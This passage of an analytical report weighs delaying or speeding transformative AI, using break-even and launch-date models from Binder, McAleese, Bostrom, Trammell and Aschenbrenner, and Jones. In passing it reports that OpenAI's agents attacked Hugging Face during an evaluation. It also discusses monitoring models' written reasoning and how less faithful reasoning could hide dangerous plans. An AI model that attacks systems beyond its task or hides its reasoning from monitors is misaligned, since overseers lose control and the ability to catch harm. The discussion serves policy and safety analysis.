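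Most policies cause much shorter delays than these. In the same example, a one-year delay has a Δp of 0.41 percentage points at the lower background risk and 0.05 points at the higher. The previous section's middle estimate of deaths gave a break-even of 0.11 points for people alive today. A one-year delay would therefore exceed the break-even at the lower background risk but not at the higher, before counting near-term costs.

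Under this rule, the acceptable transition risk depends on who is deciding. A government that sees a 1 percent annual chance of being destroyed in a war, and expects AI to protect it, would accept a transition risk of 16 percent in this example. For humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.1 percent, the acceptable level is 2 percent. The people who decide when to launch may therefore be willing to launch far too early for everyone else, even if they reason correctly.

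### Putting numbers on both risks

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimated both sides of this comparison. He began with the chance that superintelligence would have caused an existential catastrophe if someone had built it in 2022. He thought it might be 90 percent or more if nobody had done any safety work. Toby Ord's estimate for this century, which assumes a serious effort on safety, was 10 percent. McAleese chose 50 percent, and stressed how uncertain that was.

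He then guessed that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, lowers this risk by about one percentage point a year. At that rate, the problem would take about 50 years to solve. He assumed a constant rate because several trends may offset one another. Researchers solve the easiest problems first, but the field also grows, and its experiments become more relevant as AI systems come to resemble the first superintelligent ones.

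He used Ord's figures for background risk. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each carry about a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe per century, and natural disasters and natural pandemics carry less. Together these risks come to about 0.003 percent a year, about 1/300 of the yearly gain from research. If these were the only other dangers, waiting a thousand years would add only about 3 percentage points of risk.

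New technologies are a larger danger. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century, unforeseen man-made risks at another 1 in 30, and other man-made risks at 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI. McAleese is therefore unsure whether delay is good. If AI came first and humanity survived that transition, it could use AI to get through the other dangers, which it would have to survive without AI's help if AI came last.

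But the two totals don't settle whether to delay, because a one-year delay changes only one year's worth of each risk. Spread evenly over a century, the 8 percent risk from other dangers is about 0.09 percent a year. By Binder's rule, if a year of progress lowers a 50 percent transition risk by one percentage point, waiting is justified as long as background risk is below 0.01 / 0.5, or 2 percent a year. That threshold is more than 20 times the annual risk from McAleese's numbers, so they favour delay unless the other dangers are concentrated in the years just ahead.

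That margin depends almost entirely on his guess about how much risk a year of alignment research removes. If it removed only 0.04 points, the same comparison would favour speed.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) allows another estimate of background risk. Its two estimators put the chance of avoiding catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics over the next century at 97 and 98.5 percent in a world where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, and at 95 and 95.5 percent in one where this happens by the end of 2045. By these estimates, 18 years of delay would lower that chance by 2 or 3 percentage points, or 0.11 to 0.17 points a year. The estimates include some disasters that humanity would survive, and the estimators call their numbers "illegible guesses".

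They also estimated how good the future would be if AI didn't take over, which Binder and McAleese leave out. They put its value 29 or 54 percent higher if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. The value is lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments are then more likely to lead in AI. A long delay can therefore change V, the value of avoiding catastrophe, as well as Δp. Forethought warns that the same exercise on a different day might have produced a different ranking, which is a reason to test several values of V rather than adopt these estimates.

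### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

The analysis so far assumes that only AI can end the background risk. But economic growth might end it too, in which case slowing the economy could itself be dangerous. Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. In his model, faster growth raises the risk at first but gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

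*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a model in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a 100-year stage with a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe each year before it reaches safety. Its chance of survival is about 82 percent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 90 percent. If safety never comes, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration does no harm. Stopping technological progress is the worst choice, because the yearly risk then continues forever. Returning the world to its 1924 level of technology might lower this year's risk, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

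That model gives no reason to expect safety to arrive, so the economists add a government that can give up consumption to reduce risk. Let *A* be the level of technology and *x* the fraction of possible consumption that the government allows. Then

**consumption = A × x, and yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β**

where β is greater than both α and 1, and α is greater than zero. More technology raises the risk if x stays the same. But take α = 1 and β = 2, and suppose technology doubles while the government halves x. People consume exactly as much as before, and the risk changes by 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. Progress has made it possible to halve the risk without anyone becoming poorer.

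Whether a government would do this depends on what people want. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra consumption, so they are willing to give up more for safety. If this effect is strong enough, risk rises and then falls as the economy grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. There is some evidence of this behaviour. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) interprets the sharp rise in research spending on alternative energy as an example.

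The argument is much weaker for policies that speed up AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that their first result requires every technology that affects risk to speed up equally, and they give a counterexample. Suppose risk at time t is A × x, where x now represents the effect of safety tools and policies and falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² as they improve on a fixed schedule. If A grows with the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is finite and humanity may survive. If A instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A chip subsidy that doesn't also speed up safety research and lawmaking looks more like this example than like an equal speedup.

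Readers of Aschenbrenner's original draft raised other objections. One noted that in its charts, which cover several centuries, faster growth seems to increase the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. If AI arrives within that time, the long-run benefits may never come. Another doubted that competing countries would spend on safety as a single sensible planner would. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could stop risk from falling.

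Thorstad considers this the best argument that the dangerous period will be short, according to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*. He objects that it makes risk depend on how much people consume, but the worst dangers plausibly come from new technology. The later version largely answers this objection by making risk depend directly on the level of technology.

Another difficulty is that the main danger from AI may be a one-off risk when it arrives. The usual comparison is with drawing balls from an urn, where a few black ones would each end civilisation. Drawing faster brings a black ball sooner but doesn't change how many there are. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, acceleration doesn't change the total risk. Acceleration is harmful if running more experiments at once raises the risk more than proportionally (passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). A race between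 AI companies could easily have that effect, since each has less time to learn from the others' accidents.

In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, which is a good reason not to treat complete stagnation as safe. One reply to the draft suggested that if the current risk is 1 percent per century, most of it comes from existing things such as nuclear stockpiles, and halting growth might only lower it to 0.8 percent. But AI could already be advancing faster than the safest rate, and we can't tell from the model whether it is.

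### Early and late months

Extra time may be worth far more at one stage of development than at another. Bostrom divides development into two phases. In Phase 1, AGI doesn't exist yet, so researchers have to work with weaker systems and can't be sure their methods will carry over to AGI. Phase 2 begins when a company has a system it could deploy. Researchers can then study the system itself, increase its abilities gradually, and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

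He expects the burst to fade, and splits Phase 2 into four parts. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months (2a), fast for about another year (2b), about as fast as in Phase 1 for several years after that (2c), and then very slow (2d). The table illustrates this with invented rates for a system that carries a 20 percent risk when it is ready.

| Stage | Length | Risk falls each year by | Risk at the start | Fall from one extra month |
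|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | until AGI exists | 5% of itself | 20% | 0.09 points |
| Phase 2a | 3 months | 70% | 20% | 1.9 points |
| Phase 2b | 1 year | 30% | 14.8% | 0.4 points |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% | 10.4% | 0.04 points |
| Phase 2d | indefinite | 1% | 8.0% | 0.01 points |

On these numbers, the first month of delay after the system is ready lowers the risk as much as almost two years of delay beforehand. It is plausible that early delay helps so little. If chip factories had shut down for a year in 2003, AI would probably have arrived later, but researchers at the time could have done little to make today's models safer.

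However, a late month lowers the risk by 1.9 points only if the company would otherwise have launched immediately. If it already planned to wait 15 months, the next month falls in Phase 2c and lowers the risk by 0.04 points. A law that requires a late pause may therefore reduce risk far more at a careless company than at a careful one.

One argument for delaying early is that a late pause may never happen. By Phase 2, the system is very valuable to its owner, and rivals may be close behind. The system may also be dangerous before its official launch, since a company can use it internally. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. If there is only a 5 percent chance that a company would use an extra late month for safety, that month is worth about as much on average as an early one.

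Early time also allows for work that can't be rushed, such as training a new generation of researchers or creating a competent regulator. A pause of a few months in Phase 2 is too short for either. Forethought thinks that AI takeover is probably less likely if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, because governments and researchers would have time to learn and to spend more on the problem. It reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by two to six.

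Forethought also expects that if transformative AI arrives later, the final stage will be slower, and weaker AI systems that people trust will still be able to monitor stronger ones. But it gives a reason to doubt that a long delay would help: today's models learn from human writing and so understand human values fairly well, whereas a later kind of AI might not.

Slowing down early may also help because a limit on computing power could slow dangerous work more than safety work. Readers of Aschenbrenner's draft cited arguments by the researchers Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, and that work on unsafe AI benefits more from extra computing power and from many people working in parallel.

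Finally, waiting may be more dangerous in Phase 2, because nearly finished systems could help people make biological weapons or could push countries towards war. Bostrom takes this as a reason to keep late pauses short, and it is equally a reason to start slow preparatory work earlier.

An evaluator can reasonably expect a late month to be worth more than an early one if someone with the power to enforce it has committed to using it. Without that commitment, an early month may be worth more, though neither may be worth much. The boundary between early and late is less sharp in practice than in Bostrom's model, because today's systems already do part of the work of building their successors. An evaluator who thinks AI will take over AI research in 2027 should treat a halt that starts that year as a late one.

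### What is known about the rate of safety progress

Every result above depends on how fast extra time lowers the transition risk, but expert estimates mostly concern how high the risk is. McAleese reports a 2014 survey in which experts on average gave an 18 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe, and another survey in which the median answer for an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. Different people answered different questions, and a few very worried experts raise an average much more than a median, so the difference doesn't show that AI became safer between the surveys.

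Estimates of how quickly extra time reduces the risk are even further apart. McAleese has the risk falling by one percentage point a year, which is 2 percent of his starting risk. In Gan's scenario, the risk falls from 75 to 8 percent with a delay of up to a year, a cut of 89 percent. Neither rate was measured, and the two cases differ in more than the passage of time, because McAleese imagines a research field growing gradually and Gan imagines a company changing its priorities.

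The next table shows what this means for a one-year delay, before subtracting background risk.

| Transition risk if AI arrived now | Fall if a year removes 2% of the risk | Fall if it removes 20% | Fall if it removes 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 points | 1 point | 4.5 points |
| 18% | 0.4 points | 3.6 points | 16 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 10 points | 45 points |

The largest figure is about 450 times the smallest. A one-year delay misses most of the break-even thresholds in the earlier table if the smallest figure is right, but meets all of them if the largest is. Even this range leaves out cases in which delay raises the transition risk, for example because a less careful developer takes the lead.

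Automated safety research could change the rate quickly. If AI systems can find and test ways to make their successors safer, one year of delay might produce as much safety research as many years at today's pace. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes a large speed-up more believable, but it concerns progress in general. If AI doubles both the speed of safety research and the speed at which models become dangerous, the risk when transformative AI arrives may not change at all. A pause helps most if the automated researchers keep working on safety while companies stop making the models more capable.

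Someone also has to check the safety research that AI systems produce, since a system that people can't yet trust might produce flawed work that looks sound. One way to check is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. If new training methods make the reasoning shorter, harder to read or less faithful to that process, developers lose a way to notice dangerous plans. The transition risk could then rise even in a year when safety teams made progress on everything else.

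Experiments can measure how well an AI system does on a set of safety problems, or how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in a model's reasoning. To estimate Δp from these results, an evaluator has to judge whether they would hold for much more capable systems, whether companies would use the method, and how many catastrophes it would prevent. These judgments can easily differ by a factor of ten, so even a striking result in either direction leaves the rate very uncertain.

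She can still work out how fast safety progress would have to be for a policy to pass. The hypothetical one-year halt in the first section passes if it lowers the total risk of catastrophe by at least 0.12 percentage points. If the transition risk is 10 percent and background risk is 0.1 percent a year, the year of waiting adds about 0.09 points, so safety work has to remove 0.21 points, or about 2 percent of the transition risk. If background risk is 0.5 percent a year instead, safety work has to remove about 6 percent of the transition risk. If the transition risk is 50 percent and background risk is 0.1 percent a year, removing a third of one percent of the transition risk is enough.

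## Calculating the best launch date for people alive today

Binder's rule finds the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving, but it doesn't count the people who die of ordinary causes during the wait. Those deaths matter a great deal for people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within a century unless medicine changes completely. Bostrom therefore looks for the date that gives them the most years of life. He takes the person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work.

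### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom gets this by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07 percent a year, the average person would live roughly another 1,400 years (1/0.0007).

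Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives people more years on average if

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent**

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent. If medicine adds only 20 years, so that people live for another 60 instead of 40, the limit falls to 33.3 percent, or 66.7 percent if life is also twice as good.

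The 97 percent figure means only that an immediate launch gives a higher average than no launch at all. At that level of risk, everyone would almost certainly die. In a discussion of the paper, its author said it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable based on this model, although his own table of the limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later. Suppose the risk is 90 percent today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. People would then live another 140 years on average with a launch now, 40 with no launch, and about 757 with a launch in ten years.

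### The timing formula

The next version lets people choose the date. It has five quantities:

- *t* is the number of years until the launch.
- *m₀* is the yearly chance of dying before the launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
- *m₁* is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- *p₀* is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10 percent of itself each year, r = −ln(0.9) = 0.105, and after *t* years the risk is p = p₀e^(−rt).

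The expected years of life for someone alive today are

**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁**

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. To find the best date, differentiate:

E′(t) = e^(−m₀t) × [m₁ − m₀ + (m₀ + r) × p] / m₁

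This is zero when the expression in square brackets is zero, which happens when the risk has fallen to

**p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

Call this the launch threshold. Above it, another year of safety work saves more expected life than the year costs, and below it the reverse is true. Putting p₀e^(−rt) in place of *p* and solving for *t* gives the best date:

**t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]**

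If the result is negative, the risk is already below the threshold, and launching immediately is best for people alive today. The logic is almost the same as Binder's, but uses a person's yearly chance of dying instead of the background risk to humanity.

With safety improving by 10 percent a year, the threshold is 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6 percent. A system with a 5 percent risk is already below that, so the best choice is to launch immediately. At 20 percent the wait is ln(0.20/0.186)/0.105 = 0.67 years, or about eight months. At 50 percent it is 9.4 years. Bostrom gives the best wait for many other combinations, including these:

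| Risk falls each year by | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of itself | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(His full table also gives 14.3 years for a risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year. His formula gives 31.)

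Assuming a life expectancy far above 1,400 years after a successful launch would make launching now better than never launching in nearly every case, but it would change the best launch date very little. Some readers had objected that the 1,400 years are arbitrary, and that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in nearly every case. Even if people lived forever after a successful launch, m₁ would be zero and the threshold would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. The eight-month wait would shrink to five months, and the 9.4-year wait to 9.1 years. Once the life expectancy is very long, people mainly want the best chance of reaching that long life, and lengthening it further doesn't change how to do that. A much shorter life expectancy does change the date. If people would live only another 60 years after the launch, the eight-month wait would become almost 11 years.

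### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications one after another. The table shows how each affects the best wait if safety improves by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted at 3 percent | launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
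| Also, life is twice as good after the launch | launch at once | launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, people are averse to risk | launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The first two complications fit into one formula for the threshold. If *ρ* is the discount rate, and *q₀* and *q₁* are the quality of life before and after the launch, then

**threshold = [m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)] / (m₀ + ρ + r)**

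If life is no better after the launch, discounting appears only in the denominator, so it lowers the threshold and people wait longer. In this case the threshold falls from 18.6 to 15.1 percent. At a 3 percent annual discount rate, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people would have without a launch are worth 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore drops from 97 to 44 percent.

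Doubling the quality of life after the launch has the opposite effect, raising the threshold to 24.7 percent. Without discounting, the doubling would hardly matter, since the extra centuries already outweigh everything else. However good life becomes, the threshold at a 3 percent discount rate can't exceed 34 percent, so people facing a 50 percent risk should still wait about three and a half years.

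Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. To account for this risk aversion, Bostrom values a total of *x* discounted and quality-adjusted years at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ). At γ = 0 every year counts equally, and the larger γ is, the less the later years add. He uses 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, which would make 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. That figure comes from studies of ordinary lifespans, so applying it to lives of many centuries is a guess, and a larger γ would mean longer waits.

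Even for a risk-averse population, the best launch date carries a risk that many people would find shocking. If launching now would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, the best wait is 8.4 years, and the chance at launch is still 21 percent.

In the model, very long waits are best only when the danger is high and safety work is slow. With a 3 percent discount rate, a 50 percent risk and safety progress of 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 142 years. At the model's death rate, only 3 percent of people alive today would live that long, so for today's population as a whole, this is hardly different from never launching.

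Acceleration can also be optimal in the model. In one case, AGI is ten years away by default, a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and safety work lowers that risk by 5 percent a year until the system exists. The best launch date is then 1.3 years from now, 8.7 years ahead of the default. This result depends on the "safety windfall" in Bostrom's Phase 2. Without the windfall, launching early mostly loses years of safety work.

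### The death rate

The formula needs the yearly chance of dying at the time people decide whether to wait longer. Bostrom calculates it from life expectancy, so if people have 40 years left on average, he sets it at 1/40. That would be right if people of all ages were equally likely to die. But most people are young enough to be very unlikely to die soon, and their risk rises as they age.

A death rate of 2.5 percent among 8.2 billion people would mean 205 million deaths a year, or about 560,000 a day. His own figure of 170,000 a day is only 0.76 percent of the population a year. With that rate the launch threshold falls from 18.6 percent to

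(0.0076 − 0.0007) / (0.0076 + 0.105) = 6.1 percent

The eight-month wait for a system with a 20 percent risk then becomes about 11 years, and the 9.4-year wait at 50 percent becomes 20 years. At 5 percent, launching immediately is still best.

The paper doesn't include this correction, and the critics discussed below attack other assumptions. One reader made a similar point, complaining that the paper really takes the standpoint of someone over sixty with cancer. A yearly death rate of 2.5 percent is indeed roughly that of people in their early seventies in a rich country, but the complaint was about other ways of extending life, not the death rate in the formula.

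Eleven years is a little too long, because people alive today will age while they wait. If the death rate changes over time, the threshold formula still holds, with m₀ as the death rate at launch. Suppose the rate starts at 0.76 percent and rises by 3.8 percent of itself each year. People then have 40 years left on average, as in the original model, but the best wait is a little over 8 years. Two populations with the same life expectancy can therefore have different best launch dates.

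The next table repeats the earlier one with a constant death rate of 0.76 percent. Ageing would shorten all the longer waits somewhat.

| Assumptions | Risk today 20%: death rate 2.5% | 20%: death rate 0.76% | 50%: death rate 2.5% | 50%: death rate 0.76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 11.3 years | 9.4 years | 20.0 years |
| With 3 percent discounting | 2.6 years | 13.5 years | 11.3 years | 22.2 years |
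| Also, life twice as good | launch at once | 2.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, risk aversion | 1.1 years | 4.8 years | 8.4 years | 12.7 years |

The correction matters less in the last two rows because the prospect of a better life gives people a second reason to hurry, and that reason doesn't depend on how many of them die each year. The correction still adds two to five years to each wait.

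Bostrom tests other death rates, but only as changes that might happen around the time AGI arrives. If a medical breakthrough cut the death rate to the level he expects superintelligence to achieve, the best pause for a finished system with a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years at a discount rate of 1.5 percent. If new weapons or wars doubled the death rate, the best pause for a system with a 20 percent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to about half a year.

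An evaluator can use the threshold without calculating a date. She estimates the risk at the time transformative AI would arrive by default and compares it with the figure below. If the risk is higher, a short delay gives people alive today more years of life, and if it is lower, a short acceleration does.

| Risk falls each year by | Threshold at a death rate of 2.5% | Threshold at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
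| 1% of itself | 69% | 39% |
| 2% | 54% | 25% |
| 10% | 19% | 6% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Suppose the risk is 18 percent, the average answer in the 2014 survey of experts. If safety work removes 2 percent of that risk each year, as McAleese guesses, faster permits would lengthen the lives of people alive today. If it removes 10 percent each year, a halt would lengthen them instead, provided we use the actual death rate. These comparisons count only years of life and leave out income, side effects and everyone not yet born.

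If people alive a few years from now ran the model again, they might postpone the launch, but not forever. In the example with ageing, people today want to launch after about 8 years, when the risk has fallen to 8.3 percent. By then many of them have died and children have taken their place, so the death rate is lower than the original group's would be, and the new population prefers to wait a little longer. Once the risk falls to 6.1 percent, after about 11 years, even a population as young as today's gains nothing from further delay.

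In practice, the delay could last longer. Bostrom worries that the people who control the launch may never be very old or very sick, and so may always prefer to leave the launch to their successors. He expects competition to prevent this unless a single company or an international body is in charge.

### Old and young, rich and poor

The best launch date depends on a person's age. Suppose the formula uses a death rate of 0.1 percent at age 30 that doubles every eight years, which is roughly realistic. If the risk today is 20 percent, safety improves by 10 percent a year and only years of life count, a 30-year-old does best to wait about 17 years, a 50-year-old nearly 8, and a 70-year-old not at all. About half the world's people are younger than roughly 30, so if everyone voted purely out of self-interest, the majority would choose a much later date than the one that gives the most total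 years of life.

Poverty brings the best launch date forward because people whose current quality of life is low have less to lose. With a 50 percent risk, discounting and the original death rate, someone who expects life after the launch to be ten times as good would wait 4.1 years, while someone who expects it to be twice as good would wait 6.7.

Bostrom expects that giving priority to the worse off would favor an earlier launch, partly because poor people tend to have fewer years left. He doesn't calculate how much earlier. Poor countries have younger populations, but this only partly offsets their shorter lives.

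Age is harder, because there are several ways to decide whose lifespan makes them worse off:

| Who counts as worse off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| People with few years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| People who have lived few years so far | The young | Later |
| People whose whole life will be short | In rich countries, mainly people around 80 | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
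| People who haven't yet had about 70 years | The young | Much later |

The third row may seem odd. People who are now 80 were born too early to benefit from the medical progress that today's children can expect, while a 100-year-old has already lived longer than most of those children will.

Bostrom rejects the second standard with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50, but there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years so far.

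He argues against the fourth standard by citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, even in poor health. But someone can accept it and still think fairness requires putting first those who would otherwise miss out on a normal lifespan. On that view, the young have a strong claim to a later and safer launch.

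People also care about one another, so a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might accept an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### What the model leaves out

The main objection is that people want more than years of good life for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom says that he cares about future generations and that the calculation leaves this out. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Other readers pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's whole future on tiny chances of immortality.

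Even a little concern for future generations makes the best launch date much later. One reader suggested asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the example with a 20 percent initial risk, 10 percent annual progress and the original death rate, they would wait nearly 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 to about 6.4 percent. So for people alive today, the model's best date is only slightly better than waiting another decade, which would make their descendants much safer.

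Bostrom states at the start that a full judgment would have to include other important factors. In later exchanges he said that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view as his overall position, but sees it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views and wanted to see what it implies. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. His critics replied that governments plan centuries ahead for storing nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would think it terrible if humanity died out peacefully. Both sides can be right, since people may care much less about the future than about themselves and still care enough to wait ten years.

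In a related dispute about the title, one critic wanted the paper to put its central assumption up front, and Bostrom answered that the assumption is in the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. But existing people have wishes about what happens after they die, so a reader could expect the paper to count those wishes, and it mostly doesn't. Haggstrom is harsher. He thinks the limits on the analysis let Bostrom disown the reckless policy it seems to recommend, and that researchers are responsible for which calculation they publish first. Bostrom does write that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he also offers a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which policymakers could easily take as advice to hurry.

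Haggstrom also objects that the paper contains nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, though he doesn't ask for everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. Other readers raised a similar point about the surgery comparison, and the reply was that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on it.

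Other objections concern who bears the risk and who benefits. According to a footnote in the paper, the chance of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader noted that killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would then be acceptable under the simple model, though almost everyone would call it monstrous. For anyone who cares about future generations, a 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse, because killing 97 percent of people leaves survivors who can have children. The reply was that actively killing people may differ morally from letting a technology develop, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Those are reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the model includes neither, so it can't show that a 97 percent chance of extinction is acceptable.

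The model also assumes that everyone benefits from a successful launch. Readers doubted this, and some feared that a few powerful people would keep the benefits or use AI to dominate everyone else. The formula can include both worries, using the original death rate and a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year. If only a tenth of people got the longer life and the rest still had 40 years, the wait would grow from eight months to almost three years. If a failed launch led to lives as bad as the good ones would be good, instead of to death, the threshold would halve and the wait would be more than seven years.

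Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. If doctors found another treatment for ageing, people could wait for a safer launch with less risk of dying first. Bostrom gives an example in which everyone becomes confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. One reader complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety work in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would justify a later launch, but noted that the first has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for the second. An evaluator who gives such a breakthrough a substantial chance should use a lower death rate for the later years of the wait, which makes the best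 launch date later. A government could also lower that rate by spending more on research into ageing during a pause.

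## Pricing risk against growth and income

The launch-date model measures everything in years of life, but a government also has to weigh risk against money. Some economists ask how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth, and others ask how much income people should give up to reduce that risk. Both answers depend on how much people value their lives relative to their income.

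### The value of a statistical life

Few people could name a price for their own life, but people trade small risks of death for money all the time. They buy smoke alarms and bike helmets, and they expect higher pay for servicing nuclear reactors. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million.

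Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra wages in risky jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

An average 40-year-old American might live another 40 years, so $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life, about six times what the average American consumes in a year. The economist Charles Jones bases his analysis on this ratio in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

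### How long to run a dangerous technology

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* for each year it runs, but each year also carries a chance *δ* of human extinction. (This δ has nothing to do with the Treasury's symbol for impatience.) Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run the AI. If it survives, it keeps the level of consumption it has reached forever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

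**e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)**

Here *c₀* is consumption today and *u(c)* is the welfare a person gets from consuming *c*. One more year of AI raises consumption by *g × c*, and each extra unit of consumption adds *u′(c)* to welfare. The same year brings a chance δ of losing *u(c)* altogether. Society should stop when the gain equals the expected loss, which happens when

**v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ**

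The left side, *v(c)*, is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is 6 in the United States today and rises as people get richer. If AI adds 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk a year, the ratio of growth to risk, *g/δ*, is 10, so society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as income rises. γ applies to income here, whereas Bostrom's value of 0.26 applied to years of life. At γ = 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare.

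| Growth 10% a year | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 0 |

With log utility, people would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With a risk aversion (γ) of 2, they would stop using the AI after four and a half years. If the yearly extinction risk is 2 percent, the ratio of the growth rate to that risk (g/δ) is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption, so people should not start using the AI at all.

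Jones made up both risk figures, and the refusal at 2 percent also depends on the growth rate. If AI raised growth to 30 percent, the ratio of growth to risk would be 15. People with γ = 2 would then run the AI for almost three years, at a total risk of about 5 percent, and people with log utility would run it for 30 years, at a total risk of 45 percent.

### Why more income stops helping

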